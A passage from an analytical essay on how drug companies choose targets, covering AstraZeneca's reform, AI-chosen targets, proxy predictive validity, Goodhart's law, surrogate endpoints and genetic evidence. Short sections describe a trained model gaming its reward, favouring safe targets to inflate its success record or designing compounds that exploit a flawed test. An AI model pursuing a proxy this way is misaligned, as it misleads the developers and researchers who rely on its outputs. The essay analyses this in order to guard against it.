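- **Right commercial potential:** would the drug be worth having, given the alternatives?

It later added a sixth, the right culture. The company reported that the share of candidates completing Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

That would be an enormous improvement, but probably less of it came from choosing better targets than the headline figure suggests, because the period is too short. In the standard model of drug development, a candidate takes seven and a half years to go from nomination to the end of Phase III, and 2012–2016 is only five years, so hardly any candidate could have gone the whole way within it. The 19% almost certainly combines the results of different projects at different stages, and most of the drugs that finished Phase III by 2016 must have acted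 on targets that the company chose before the reform. The company may have become better at deciding which of its existing projects to continue, which is also a kind of taste, but the figure is weak evidence about the quality of the targets it chose after 2011.

The AstraZeneca evidence also mixes taste with execution. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 contribution to the debate over animal testing, notes that the company changed its target validation, dosing models, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing together, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. It adds that safety problems accounted for more than half of the project closures in the original review. A company could avoid many of those failures by making safer molecules for the same targets.

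AstraZeneca's results would probably have improved somewhat even without the reform, which started after an unusually bad period. Any such period is partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat itself, and there was no comparison group to separate this effect from the reform's. The people who ran the reform also evaluated it, and everyone who wrote the company's analyses was an employee and shareholder. The first analysis appeared while AstraZeneca was fighting off a $117 billion takeover bid from Pfizer, when evidence of better research was very useful to the company. None of this makes the numbers false, and AstraZeneca deserves some credit for publishing its failures.

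AstraZeneca did slightly worse than average in an outside comparison of 18 large companies by Schuhmacher and colleagues. It put 129 new active ingredients into trials between 2006 and 2022 and won 17 approvals, a rate of 13.2%, while the average company's rate was 14.3%. The period covers years before and after the reform, so AstraZeneca could have improved a lot from a poor start and still have come out near the average.

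Those figures are little evidence that any company chooses better than the rest. Together the 18 companies had 274 approvals from 2,092 ingredients, or about 13%. If each company had exactly that chance with each ingredient, luck alone would produce differences at least as large as these more than half the time (the chi-squared statistic is 14.5, against an expected 17). The top of the published range, 23% for Amgen, also seems to be an error, since 13 approvals from 95 ingredients is 14%. Real differences in taste could still exist, because even the companies with the most ingredients have too few approvals for small differences to show.

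BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) also objects that AstraZeneca's data cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug. New biology would be a harder test of the framework. A company can raise its success rate by picking targets that others have already shown to work, and the first of the five questions may encourage this because it requires strong evidence. According to Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, incremental drug candidates are easier to evaluate, but novel ones are more likely to inspire successful drugs later, including at other companies. A model trained to maximise its success rate would learn to prefer the safe choices, which would make its record look excellent.

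### Rewarding people for stopping

AstraZeneca added its sixth R in response to a problem with incentives. Before the reform, Krol explains, the company judged teams by how many compounds they had in active testing, so teams promoted anything that met the minimum standard. One project had seven back-up molecules in the same family, and all seven failed because of the same toxicology finding. Drug researchers call this behaviour progression-seeking, because the team aims to get its project to the next stage. A truth-seeking team tries to find out as early and cheaply as possible whether the project will fail.

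McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, compare drug projects to sealed boxes moving down a line. Most are empty, but nobody can open them until the end. Because the line has limited room, every empty box left on it keeps out another that might contain a drug. They argue that in the 1990s companies halved development times by speeding up the few projects that would succeed, but paid too little attention to stopping the rest. They expect small companies to be even worse at stopping failing projects, because a start-up may have only one drug and its owners often hope to sell the firm to someone more optimistic than they are.

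Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, found evidence that companies hold on to drug projects for bad reasons. They looked at trials delayed by events that appeared unrelated to the project's quality. Such a delay should not make a drug more promising, yet companies became substantially less likely to stop the project afterwards. The effect was stronger when the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price and when the chief executive had personally started the project.

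Several companies made expensive attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease with drugs that block BACE, an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. According to *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, a third BACE drug entered Phase III after the first two had failed to show a benefit, and a fourth entered after the third had failed. The article blames organisational pressure. A single failure shouldn't end a hypothesis, and companies could reasonably have thought that the earlier patients were already too ill to benefit, but that explanation was harder to defend by the fourth attempt.

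Companies that are better at stopping projects also tend to get better results. *R&D productivity* (2014), a post by the European drug industry's trade body, EFPIA, summarises an analysis of 842 molecules from 416 companies. The strongest correlate of success was a high rate of stopping projects before human trials or during Phase I. Company size made no difference. Success was also correlated with having long-serving research leaders. The analysts took this as a sign of good judgment, but companies are also more likely to keep leaders whose drugs have succeeded. In *Sterile Information*, Shaywitz (2023) gives a similar account of Eli Lilly, whose research recovered under Daniel Skovronsky after a difficult decade. Skovronsky had recognised that commercial needs, rather than the best science, were driving key decisions.

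Stopping projects doesn't prove taste either. A team rewarded for stopping projects could stop good ones, and nobody would ever find out. The better remedy is to make people state their expectations in advance and then check them. GSK has taken the first step. *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)* describes a method in which teams set out what they know and don't know about a compound and calculate its chance of having the intended effect on the body. GSK expects to see this number at early reviews of every project. The paper adds that in time it would be interesting to see how well the number predicts success. Until someone checks this, it's unclear whether GSK's more transparent way of making decisions is also a better one.

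Incentives also distort the data used to train models. A model can be rewarded when a project reaches its next stage, which happens years before the final result, but these decisions don't depend only on the project's merit. At AstraZeneca before 2011, a move into Phase II partly reflected how the company counted compounds. A model trained on those decisions would learn to predict what a committee approves.

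### Targets chosen with AI

Companies have used AI to choose drug targets for about a decade, but many so-called AI-discovered drugs are molecules that AI helped design for targets people already knew about. That design work may be very useful, but it is execution rather than target selection. A smaller group of projects used AI to choose the target or to match an existing compound to a new disease.

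| Drug | What AI contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Chose the target, TNIK, for a lung disease, and designed the molecule | Encouraging Phase IIa results, published in 2025 |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Helped choose the targets, the Trk receptors, for eczema | Safe, but failed on efficacy in Phase IIa in 2023 |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 (suggested by BenevolentAI) | Matched an existing arthritis drug to a new disease | Reduced deaths in large trials; US approval in 2022 |
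| REC-994 (Recursion) | Matched an existing compound to a disease of blood vessels in the brain, using images of cells | Recursion stopped it in 2025, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus and Schrödinger, now Takeda) | Computation helped design a molecule for a known target, TYK2 | Succeeded in Phase III for psoriasis in 2025 |
| EXS-21546 (Exscientia) | Helped design a molecule for a known target, the A2A receptor | Exscientia stopped it in 2023 |

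Rentosertib is the clearest test of a target chosen with AI. Around 2019, Insilico's software used published research and data on gene activity in diseased tissue to rank possible targets for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar. It identified TNIK, an enzyme researchers knew mainly from work on cancer. The company's AI then helped design rentosertib to block TNIK, and Insilico had a candidate ready about 18 months after identifying the target.

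*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's Phase IIa trial. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

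A difference of 119 ml would matter to patients if it lasted. But the groups were so small that the 95% range for the difference, calculated from the published margins of error, runs from about −11 ml to 248 ml, which just includes zero. The trial also compared three doses with placebo, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. Xu and colleagues called for larger and longer trials. Until there are results from one, Insilico's choice of TNIK is promising and has passed an early test, about six years after the company made it.

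Feedback on baricitinib came much faster. BenevolentAI suggested it for COVID-19 in February 2020, and large trials had shown within about two years that it saved lives, because the drug already existed and severe COVID-19 runs its course in weeks. This is good evidence that AI-assisted searching can find something valuable, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was right. The original suggestion emphasised an enzyme called AAK1, which might help the virus enter cells, whereas doctors mostly credit the drug's benefit to its already well-known ability to calm inflammation.

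Zasocitinib has gone further in development than rentosertib, and its developers can reasonably present it as a success for computational drug design. But it adds almost nothing to the evidence on choosing targets, because another company's drug for the same target, TYK2, won approval for psoriasis in 2022. Takeda therefore knew the target worked before its own Phase III trials had finished.

The most widely quoted success rates don't make this distinction. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted drugs from AI-focused companies up to the end of 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 had succeeded, far above the usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 had. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe, so the Phase I result suggests that AI companies make safe molecules, or that they often work on targets whose safety others have already explored. The Phase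 II result is more relevant to the choice of targets, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Even if AI drugs succeeded only at the industry's usual Phase II rate of 28%, four or more successes out of ten would happen about 30% of the time.

So few cases can rule out only extreme claims. BEN-2293 failed, so AI-assisted target choice is not close to infallible, though baricitinib shows that it isn't worthless. It would take hundreds of finished projects to detect whether a platform's targets succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%. BenevolentAI and Insilico also made these choices with software from 2020 or earlier, so even a clear verdict on them would be little evidence about the taste of a model released in 2026.

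## How accurate an early signal must be

Companies finish too few projects to train a model on final results alone. A model that learns to choose targets will mostly have to learn from proxies, which are early measurements, such as a drug's effect in mice, that stand in for the result in patients. Every proxy is sometimes wrong. A fairly simple calculation shows how much these errors matter, and when it makes more sense to look for a better proxy than to score more candidates with the current one.

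### A model of choosing by proxy

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) treats drug research as a search through a large pool of candidate molecules or targets. Each candidate has a proxy score, Y, and a true value, R, which is how well it would do in patients. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are measured in standard deviations from the pool's average. The correlation between Y and R, written ρ, is the proxy's predictive validity. The proxy ranks candidates perfectly at ρ = 1 and no better than chance at ρ = 0.

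The company advances every candidate that scores above a threshold y. A candidate is good if its true value is above a second, usually very high, threshold. The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that the company advances, and the false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that it advances. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of advanced candidates that are good. Companies care a lot about PPV because each stage costs more per candidate than the one before.

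When good candidates are rare, a test can have respectable error rates and a terrible PPV. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidates are good, and a test passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It advances 80 good candidates along with 9,990 bad ones, so its PPV is 0.8%. Companies therefore use several tests in a row. Each test multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by its true positive rate (TPR) divided by its false positive rate (FPR):

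good ÷ bad at the end = (good ÷ bad at the start) × (TPR₁ ÷ FPR₁) × (TPR₂ ÷ FPR₂) × (TPR₃ ÷ FPR₃)

After three tests like the one above, about 51 good candidates and 100 bad ones remain, a PPV of 34%. If each test passes 20% of the bad candidates instead of 10%, about 800 bad ones remain and the PPV drops to 6%. In both cases the company rejects 49 of its 100 good candidates.

This calculation assumes that each test is as accurate on candidates that passed earlier tests as it would be on new ones. In practice, tests often make the same mistakes, so a bad candidate that passes one will probably pass the next. Scannell and Bosley consider a case in which a tenth of candidates are good, each test passes the top tenth, and the tests correlate with one another as strongly as they do with the truth. A single test with ρ = 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two tests with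 ρ = 0.7 have to screen 33, and three with ρ = 0.6 have to screen 70.

A second test can even make the choice of candidates worse. Say the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, and the second has a correlation of 0.8 with the first test but only 0.2 with the truth. The second test mostly measures the first one's errors. Among candidates with the same score on the first test, those that do well on the second tend to be worse, because more of their first score came from error. So scientists can't validate a new laboratory model just by showing that it agrees with an old one.

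### Better proxies or wider searches

In this model, the average true value of the candidates that advance is

ρ × φ(y) ÷ (1 − Φ(y))

where φ(y) is the height of the bell curve at the threshold and 1 − Φ(y) is the share of candidates above it. The fraction is the average proxy score of the candidates that advance. Multiplying by ρ allows for the part of a high score that is luck or error: at ρ = 0.5, a candidate that scores 2 has a true value of only 1 on average.

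The table applies the model to two proxies. The PPV columns assume that one candidate in 1,000 is good.

| Candidates that advance | Average true value, ρ = 0.5 | Average true value, ρ = 0.6 | PPV, ρ = 0.5 | PPV, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Top 0.1% | 1.68 | 2.02 | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| Top 0.01% | 1.98 | 2.38 | 10% | 19% |

A company that advances the top 1% of candidates using a proxy with ρ = 0.5 gets an average of 1.33. Improving the proxy to 0.6 raises the average to 1.60. Scoring ten times as many candidates with the original proxy and advancing the same number, now the top 0.1%, raises it slightly more, to 1.68.

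Scannell and Bosley make a much stronger claim for the better proxy. They found that when successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in ρ can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the size of the search. The difference is partly because they use PPV, which counts only candidates that clear a high bar, so a small shift in the average can change it a lot. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 always raises the average by 20%, but in the top row it raises PPV by about half.

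That can't be the whole explanation, because the wider search also raises PPV, from 2.3% to 5.4%. How selective the company already is also matters, because each tenfold widening of the search adds less to the average than the one before (0.35, then 0.30), while a higher ρ multiplies whatever average the company already has. A company already taking the top 0.01% would raise its PPV from 10% to about 16% by searching ten times as widely again, but to 19% by improving the proxy. Improving a weak proxy helps even more. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues calculate that at this level of selection, going from ρ = 0.4 to 0.5 raises PPV from 5% to 10%, which would otherwise take a search about 40 times as wide. They say the better proxy has the advantage across "much of the parameter space", though this may not include companies that select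 only lightly.

Scannell and colleagues' favourite example is antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes, partly in infected mice, and found the first sulfa drug. Around 1995 GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 automated screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against single bacterial proteins, and none led to a broad-spectrum drug worth trying in people. In the model, the best of 200 compounds picked with ρ = 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million picked with ρ = 0.2. The comparison is a little unfair to the later chemists, who wanted drugs against many kinds of bacteria and had compound collections poorly suited to finding them. Scannell and colleagues reply that the industry found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s with methods similar to Domagk's.

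Choosing targets differs from screening molecules because the pool is small. Chemists can always make more compounds, but humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and an AI model can score all of them for a given disease. The top 1% is 200 targets, far more than a company can pursue, while the top 0.1% is a more manageable 20. Once the model has scored every gene, a better proxy is the only way to improve the list of single-protein targets. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising predictive validity by 0.1 across all the work before Phase I is worth nearly as much to a company as doubling the profit on every drug it launches.

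### Why ρ is hard to measure

Because companies rarely test the candidates they reject, they can measure ρ only among high scorers. Those scores hardly vary, so the correlation looks much weaker than it is. If ρ is 0.5 across the whole pool, it is only about 0.18 within the top 1%. A company would need about 250 finished projects to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.18 from zero.

Statisticians can correct for this if they know how the scores vary across the whole pool and if the relationship is the same below the threshold as above it. But companies rarely choose candidates by a single score, and they often don't record what they rejected. Even with a random sample, telling a proxy with ρ = 0.5 from one with ρ = 0.6 would take about 760 candidates for each proxy, by the same statistical convention as before, and every candidate would need a result in patients.

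Scannell and colleagues suggest testing the proxy on drugs whose results are already known, including failures. This is practical where companies have already tried many drugs, but a new proxy tends to be least needed there. They also suggest asking scientists for a numerical estimate of ρ, with a range, instead of a rating such as "4 out of 5". The estimates may be poor, but the company can at least check them later.

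Scannell and Bosley's model assumes normal distributions. When they tried others, the results were often similar and sometimes different. The model also assumes that ρ is the same among the highest scorers as everywhere else, and that the company picks from a fixed pool. These two assumptions are reasonable for a chemist working through a shelf of compounds, but training a model against a proxy can make them false.

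### When a learner optimises the proxy

If developers reward a model for high proxy scores, training will push it toward whatever scores well, including candidates very different from those used to measure ρ. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways this happens, two of which matter here. Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall already in the formula. At ρ = 0.5, a candidate that scores 4 will turn out to be worth about 2. This shortfall is predictable, and candidates with higher scores are still better. Extremal Goodhart is worse because the search reaches candidates for which the old correlation no longer holds, often with little warning.

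An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. A laboratory has a million compounds and a proxy with ρ = 0.5. The proxy is a test that measures light, and 100 of the compounds happen to glow. They all score 6, higher than any ordinary compound is likely to score, but their average true value is zero. They are so rare that the correlation across the whole pool is still 0.499, so a random check of a few thousand compounds would probably find nothing wrong. If the laboratory takes the top 1%, the average true value is 1.32, almost the same as without the glowing compounds, and if it takes the top 0.1%, the average is 1.53. The top 0.01% contains only the 100 glowing compounds, so the average falls to zero, and a model trained on this score would learn to design compounds that glow.

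El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out mathematically when optimisation goes wrong like this. They write the proxy as the true goal plus an error and ask what happens to the correlation among the very top scorers. If both goal and error are normal, the correlation shrinks towards zero extremely slowly, so selecting harder keeps helping. If large errors are much more common than large true values, the correlation can become negative, and selecting harder makes the result worse. As a rough guide for that bad case, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

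√(1 ÷ ρ² − 1)

With ρ = 0.9, this means taking at least about the top half. Taking only the top 1% safely would require ρ = 0.99995, which is far higher than any proxy in biology achieves.

Those results mostly assume that the size of the error does not depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found that doing so makes little difference when large errors are rare. They also give an example in which large errors are common and over-optimising still does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same analysis to AI training in general, because whatever developers train a model to maximise is at best a proxy for what they want. So the behaviour of a few extreme candidates matters more than the overall ρ, and drug researchers usually know even less about that behaviour than about ρ.

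How much this matters for targets depends on how freely the model can create candidates. A model that ranks 20,000 existing genes can't invent a new one to exploit flaws in the test, but it can still favour the genes on which the test is most misleading. A model that designs molecules or writes research proposals has far more ways to produce something that only looks good. Developers can keep a second proxy out of training and stop training when it no longer improves along with the first. This would catch the glowing compounds if the second test didn't use light, but it would miss any candidate that falsely passes both tests for the same reason.

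### When an early outcome can replace a late one

So far, ρ has been a correlation across candidates, measuring whether the drugs that score well early also tend to work. Researchers often have a correlation across patients instead, for example that people with lower cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. This doesn't establish that every drug that lowers cholesterol will prevent heart attacks.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989. An early outcome is a valid surrogate for a late one if

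P(late outcome | early outcome, treatment) = P(late outcome | early outcome)

In words, once you know a patient's early outcome, knowing whether the patient took the drug doesn't help you predict the late one any better. This would fail if, for example, the drug also harmed the heart in a way that didn't show up in cholesterol.

Without this condition, even the direction of the effect can be wrong. *Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate improves the true outcome, and yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. The following made-up case is based on an example in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003). Bowel cancer develops from growths called adenomas, but only some are dangerous. Suppose a drug removes many harmless adenomas and promotes a few dangerous ones.

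| Per 1,000 people | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| People with an adenoma | 400 | 300 |
| People with a dangerous adenoma | 40 | 60 |
| People who get cancer (half of those with a dangerous adenoma) | 20 | 30 |

The drug reduces adenomas by a quarter and increases cancer by half. In both groups, everyone who gets cancer had an adenoma first, so adenomas predict cancer. But a person with an adenoma has a 5% risk of cancer without the drug and a 10% risk with it, which violates Prentice's condition. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* shows that the same reversal is possible even when the surrogate and the true outcome correlate perfectly within each group, because the line relating them can differ between the groups.

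This has happened with real drugs. Hormone therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, but a large randomised trial found that it increased heart problems. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that patients who took it were more likely to die of heart problems.

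*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* includes Tyler VanderWeele's questions for spotting misleading surrogates. He points to several ways a surrogate can mislead. The treatment may do harm by another route. Something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate only in patients whose outcome doesn't depend on it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that randomising patients doesn't rule out a common cause, because only the treatment is assigned at random, not the surrogate value.

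*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Patients with higher surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes. The treatment must not shift surrogate values downwards at any level. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who took the treatment must do at least as well as those who didn't. Old data can support the first condition, and a short trial can check the second. The third is hard to check for a new drug because it requires the late outcomes that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

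### Combining several early outcomes

Economists have the same problem with job training and schooling, whose effects on earnings take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome. They first take an older dataset that contains both early and late outcomes and fit a formula that predicts the late ones from the early ones. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average prediction for the treated group with that for the control group. In the simplest version,

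predicted late effect = sum over early outcomes of (effect on that outcome × its weight in the formula)

Measuring several early outcomes is safer than measuring one because a treatment may work by more than one route. Several outcomes are also harder to game. An advertiser who counts only clicks will reward clickbait, but will do so less often if they also count time spent on the website.

The method gives the right answer under three assumptions. Treatment in the new experiment must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for people's characteristics. The early outcomes together must meet Prentice's condition. The relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. If the new experiment has no late outcomes yet, nobody can test these assumptions with the data available.

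One test of the surrogate index used a 1980s job-training programme in Riverside, California. The index was fitted to data on 13,725 people in three other parts of the state, with Riverside's long-term results hidden. Over nine years, the programme had raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Using only the first 18 months of Riverside data, the index predicted a rise of 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect in those 18 months would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded.

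That result is impressive, but the test was easier than most drug problems would be. The early outcomes were mostly employment and earnings, which the researchers also wanted to predict, and the first 18 months were part of the nine-year average. With only three months of data the index predicted 1.1 points, and someone running the programme at the time would not have known how long to wait. The comparability assumption also failed its statistical test, as people in Riverside ended up with employment about one point lower than people elsewhere with similar characteristics and early records. This error was too small to ruin the prediction, but when Athey and colleagues dropped the assumption altogether, they could only place the effect between −7.6 and 19.4 points.

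They propose building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. This could work well for job-training programmes, which resemble one another. New drug targets are harder because drugs aimed at them may act on the disease by a route that no earlier drug has used, and *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* warns that a surrogate established for one class of drugs can fail for another. A model trained on old surrogates will therefore be least reliable for drugs with novel targets, where companies also have the least other evidence to go on.

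## Early signals for drug targets: genetics, laboratory models and biomarkers

A company can get early evidence about a target from human genetics, from experiments in cells and animals, and, once it has a drug to give people, from biomarkers such as blood cholesterol. Genetic evidence may exist before a project starts, while laboratory results take months or a few years. Biomarkers often respond within weeks of treatment, but treatment usually starts about six years after the company chooses its target. Genetics deserves the closest look because researchers have checked genetic evidence against thousands of past projects, which nobody has done for most laboratory models.

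### Why a gene variant resembles a trial

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the drug, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Chance also determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits. A child who inherits a copy that makes less of some protein is rather like someone taking a mild drug against that protein for life. Many differences between sick and healthy people are effects of the disease, but an inherited variant can't be, because it came first.

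The best-known example is PCSK9, a protein that limits how much LDL cholesterol the liver removes from the blood. In 2003 researchers found that some families with very high cholesterol had mutations that made PCSK9 overactive, which suggested that a drug to block it would lower cholesterol. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported on people with the opposite kind of mutation. Among 3,363 Black Americans followed for 15 years, the 2.6% with a disabled copy of the gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol on average and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. Researchers also found a healthy woman with no working copy, a hint that blocking the protein would be safe.

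US regulators approved two PCSK9 drugs in 2015, 12 years after the discovery of the mutations. *Neuronal Circuit-Based Computer Modeling as a Phenotypic Strategy for CNS R&D* calls that interval amazingly short, and it probably was. Even though natural mutations had already shown the effect of changing the target, drug developers still waited over a decade for their own results.

A genetic variant imitates a drug imperfectly. It acts from before birth, whereas most patients start treatment after decades of damage, and it usually changes the protein only slightly. The small size of the change matters less than one might expect, because a drug can have a much larger effect on the protein. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, point out that a common variant near PCSK9 has only a small effect on heart disease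 but still identifies PCSK9 as an excellent target.

### How much genetic support helps

Most genetic evidence about common diseases comes from genome-wide association studies (GWASs), which compare many people's DNA to find variants that are more common in those with a disease. The other main source is Mendelian diseases, which can result from a fault in a single gene.

Minikel and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence with their 29,476 target–disease pairs. They counted a pair as having genetic support if a study had linked the target's gene to a trait sufficiently similar to the disease. They measured similarity from 0 to 1, using the positions of the two terms in a standard medical vocabulary, and required at least 0.8. Only 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%, qualified. For pairs that reached human trials, they then calculated

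relative success = (share of supported pairs that launched) ÷ (share of unsupported pairs that launched)

Supported projects were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as unsupported ones, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 3.0. If 9% of unsupported projects succeed, about 23% of supported ones do, so more than three quarters of supported projects still fail. If one project in ten succeeds overall, this ratio corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.3 in the predictive-validity model.

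Mendelian evidence had a higher relative success, 3.7, probably partly because researchers know which gene causes a Mendelian disease, while a GWAS often points to a stretch of DNA containing several genes. The size of a variant's effect made no detectable difference.

Relative success was above 3 in blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, but genetics showed no clear benefit in skin, eye and musculoskeletal diseases. Minikel and colleagues suspect that genetics helps less where drugs mainly relieve symptoms. A painkiller can work for dozens of diseases without acting on the cause of any, so variants in its target's gene don't necessarily affect the risk of those diseases. In line with this, relative success was lower in areas where drugs for each target treated many different diseases.

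The pattern across trial phases also makes biological sense, because genetics helps most in Phase II, the first real test of the target. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) report in *ct-validation* that the original data give a relative success of 1.08 in Phase I, 1.57 in Phase II and 1.28 from Phase III to launch. (These multiply to about 2.2 instead of 2.6 because the overall figure treats unfinished projects differently.)

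Failed trials show a similar pattern. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a language model to classify the reasons researchers gave for stopping 28,561 trials early. Trials that stopped because the drug didn't seem to work had 39% lower odds of genetic support than other trials. Trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic showed no such difference, which is reassuring, since the pandemic should have disrupted trials regardless of how good their targets were. However, trials that stopped for lack of patients also had less genetic support. Perhaps researchers sometimes cite poor recruitment when they have lost confidence in a project.

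A company still can't tell from this evidence how many of the genes on a GWAS list would make good targets. By 2023, GWASs had linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes. Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes with Mendelian evidence related to the disease, and four of them (21%) were targets of launched drugs. Among genes without Mendelian evidence, only one of the 217 from GWASs before 2020 and two of the 645 from later GWASs were targets of launched drugs, under 0.5% in both groups. Most of these genes have never had a drug aimed at them, so the rest are not all failures. But a model that treated every association as a promising target would produce a very long list with little basis for choosing where to start.

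Companies have made little use of genetics. Minikel and colleagues estimate that only 1.1% of genetically supported target-disease pairs have reached human trials, and active projects were barely more likely to have genetic support than abandoned ones (4.8% against 4.2%). *Disease stages and therapeutic hypotheses in two decades of neurodegenerative disease* found that 429 of 577 trials of novel hypotheses in four neurodegenerative diseases had no direct genetic support, and that the supported share did not grow over time. Some supported targets are hard to reach with a drug, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even when companies already have a drug for a target, they tend to pass over the diseases genetically linked to it.

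### Mismatched diseases and missing directions

*Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?*, a 2026 blog post by a writer who strongly favours using genetics, reports many odd entries in the data behind the 2.6. Companies have tested PCSK9 drugs for acute coronary syndrome, among other diseases. The closest genetic match in the data was myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, with a similarity of 0.733. That is below the cutoff of 0.8, so PCSK9, the best example of genetically guided drug discovery, counts as unsupported for this disease. Melanoma and a tumour of the adrenal gland score 0.805 and count as a match. The data also list statins' target as three separate successes, under three disease names that all mean roughly "too much fat in the blood".

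The data also don't distinguish drugs that block a target from drugs that activate it. A drug that blocks PCSK9 protects the heart and one that activated it would do harm, but both would count as genetically supported. Researchers can often work out whether to block or activate a target if the evidence is good enough. In *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies*, the direction suggested by uncommon protein-altering variants agreed with the drug's action 92% of the time. Such evidence is scarce, though. *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development* (2025) examined 47,822 gene–disease pairs with drugs and found that only 541 had genetic associations that passed a strict statistical test.

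A reader of the blog post replied that most of these errors would make genetics look less useful than it is. This is true of random mismatches and wrong directions, because they put poor projects in the supported group and good ones in the unsupported group. But duplicates, such as one success counted three times, can inflate the ratio, and they certainly make the estimate look more precise than it is.

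Kostiuk and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the data by swapping the sources one at a time.

| Genetic evidence | Trial records | Relative success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original commercial database | 2.63 |
| Original, with diseases matched in another vocabulary | Original commercial database | 2.72 |
| Several public sources pooled | Original commercial database | 2.65 |
| Several public sources pooled | One curated public source | 2.92 |
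| Several public sources pooled | Several public sources pooled | 1.52 |

Changing the genetic evidence made almost no difference, but pooling the trial records cut the advantage sharply. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because the pooled records count 36% of projects as successes, up from 14%, and when 36% of ordinary projects succeed, even a perfect signal can't raise the success rate more than about 2.8-fold. Pooling also changed the ranking of the evidence sources, moving one catalogue of disease-causing mutations from best, at 4.39, to worst, at 1.18. Anyone who trains a model on old projects should therefore worry at least as much about the outcome records as about the genetic evidence.

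A GWAS signal also has to be traced to a gene, and a more complex method has so far done no better at this than a simple one. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 992 target–disease pairs. Picking the gene nearest to the signal raised the odds of an approved drug 3.8-fold. A machine-learning score that combined many kinds of data raised them 3.4-fold, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the gene whose activity varied along with the signal did not raise the odds, and when this method disagreed with the nearest-gene rule, only one of its 34 picks had become the target of a launched drug.

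Tsepilov and colleagues, who helped develop the machine-learning score, report that it beats the nearest-gene rule on a list of known causal genes. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a method can match experts' lists more closely without being better at finding drugs. They also found a relative success of 4.8 for targets with a protein-altering variant and links to two to five broad disease areas. Genes linked to many more areas did worse, perhaps because interfering with them causes more side effects. But the researchers chose this combination of criteria using the same outcomes they then used to score it, so it will probably do less well on new projects.

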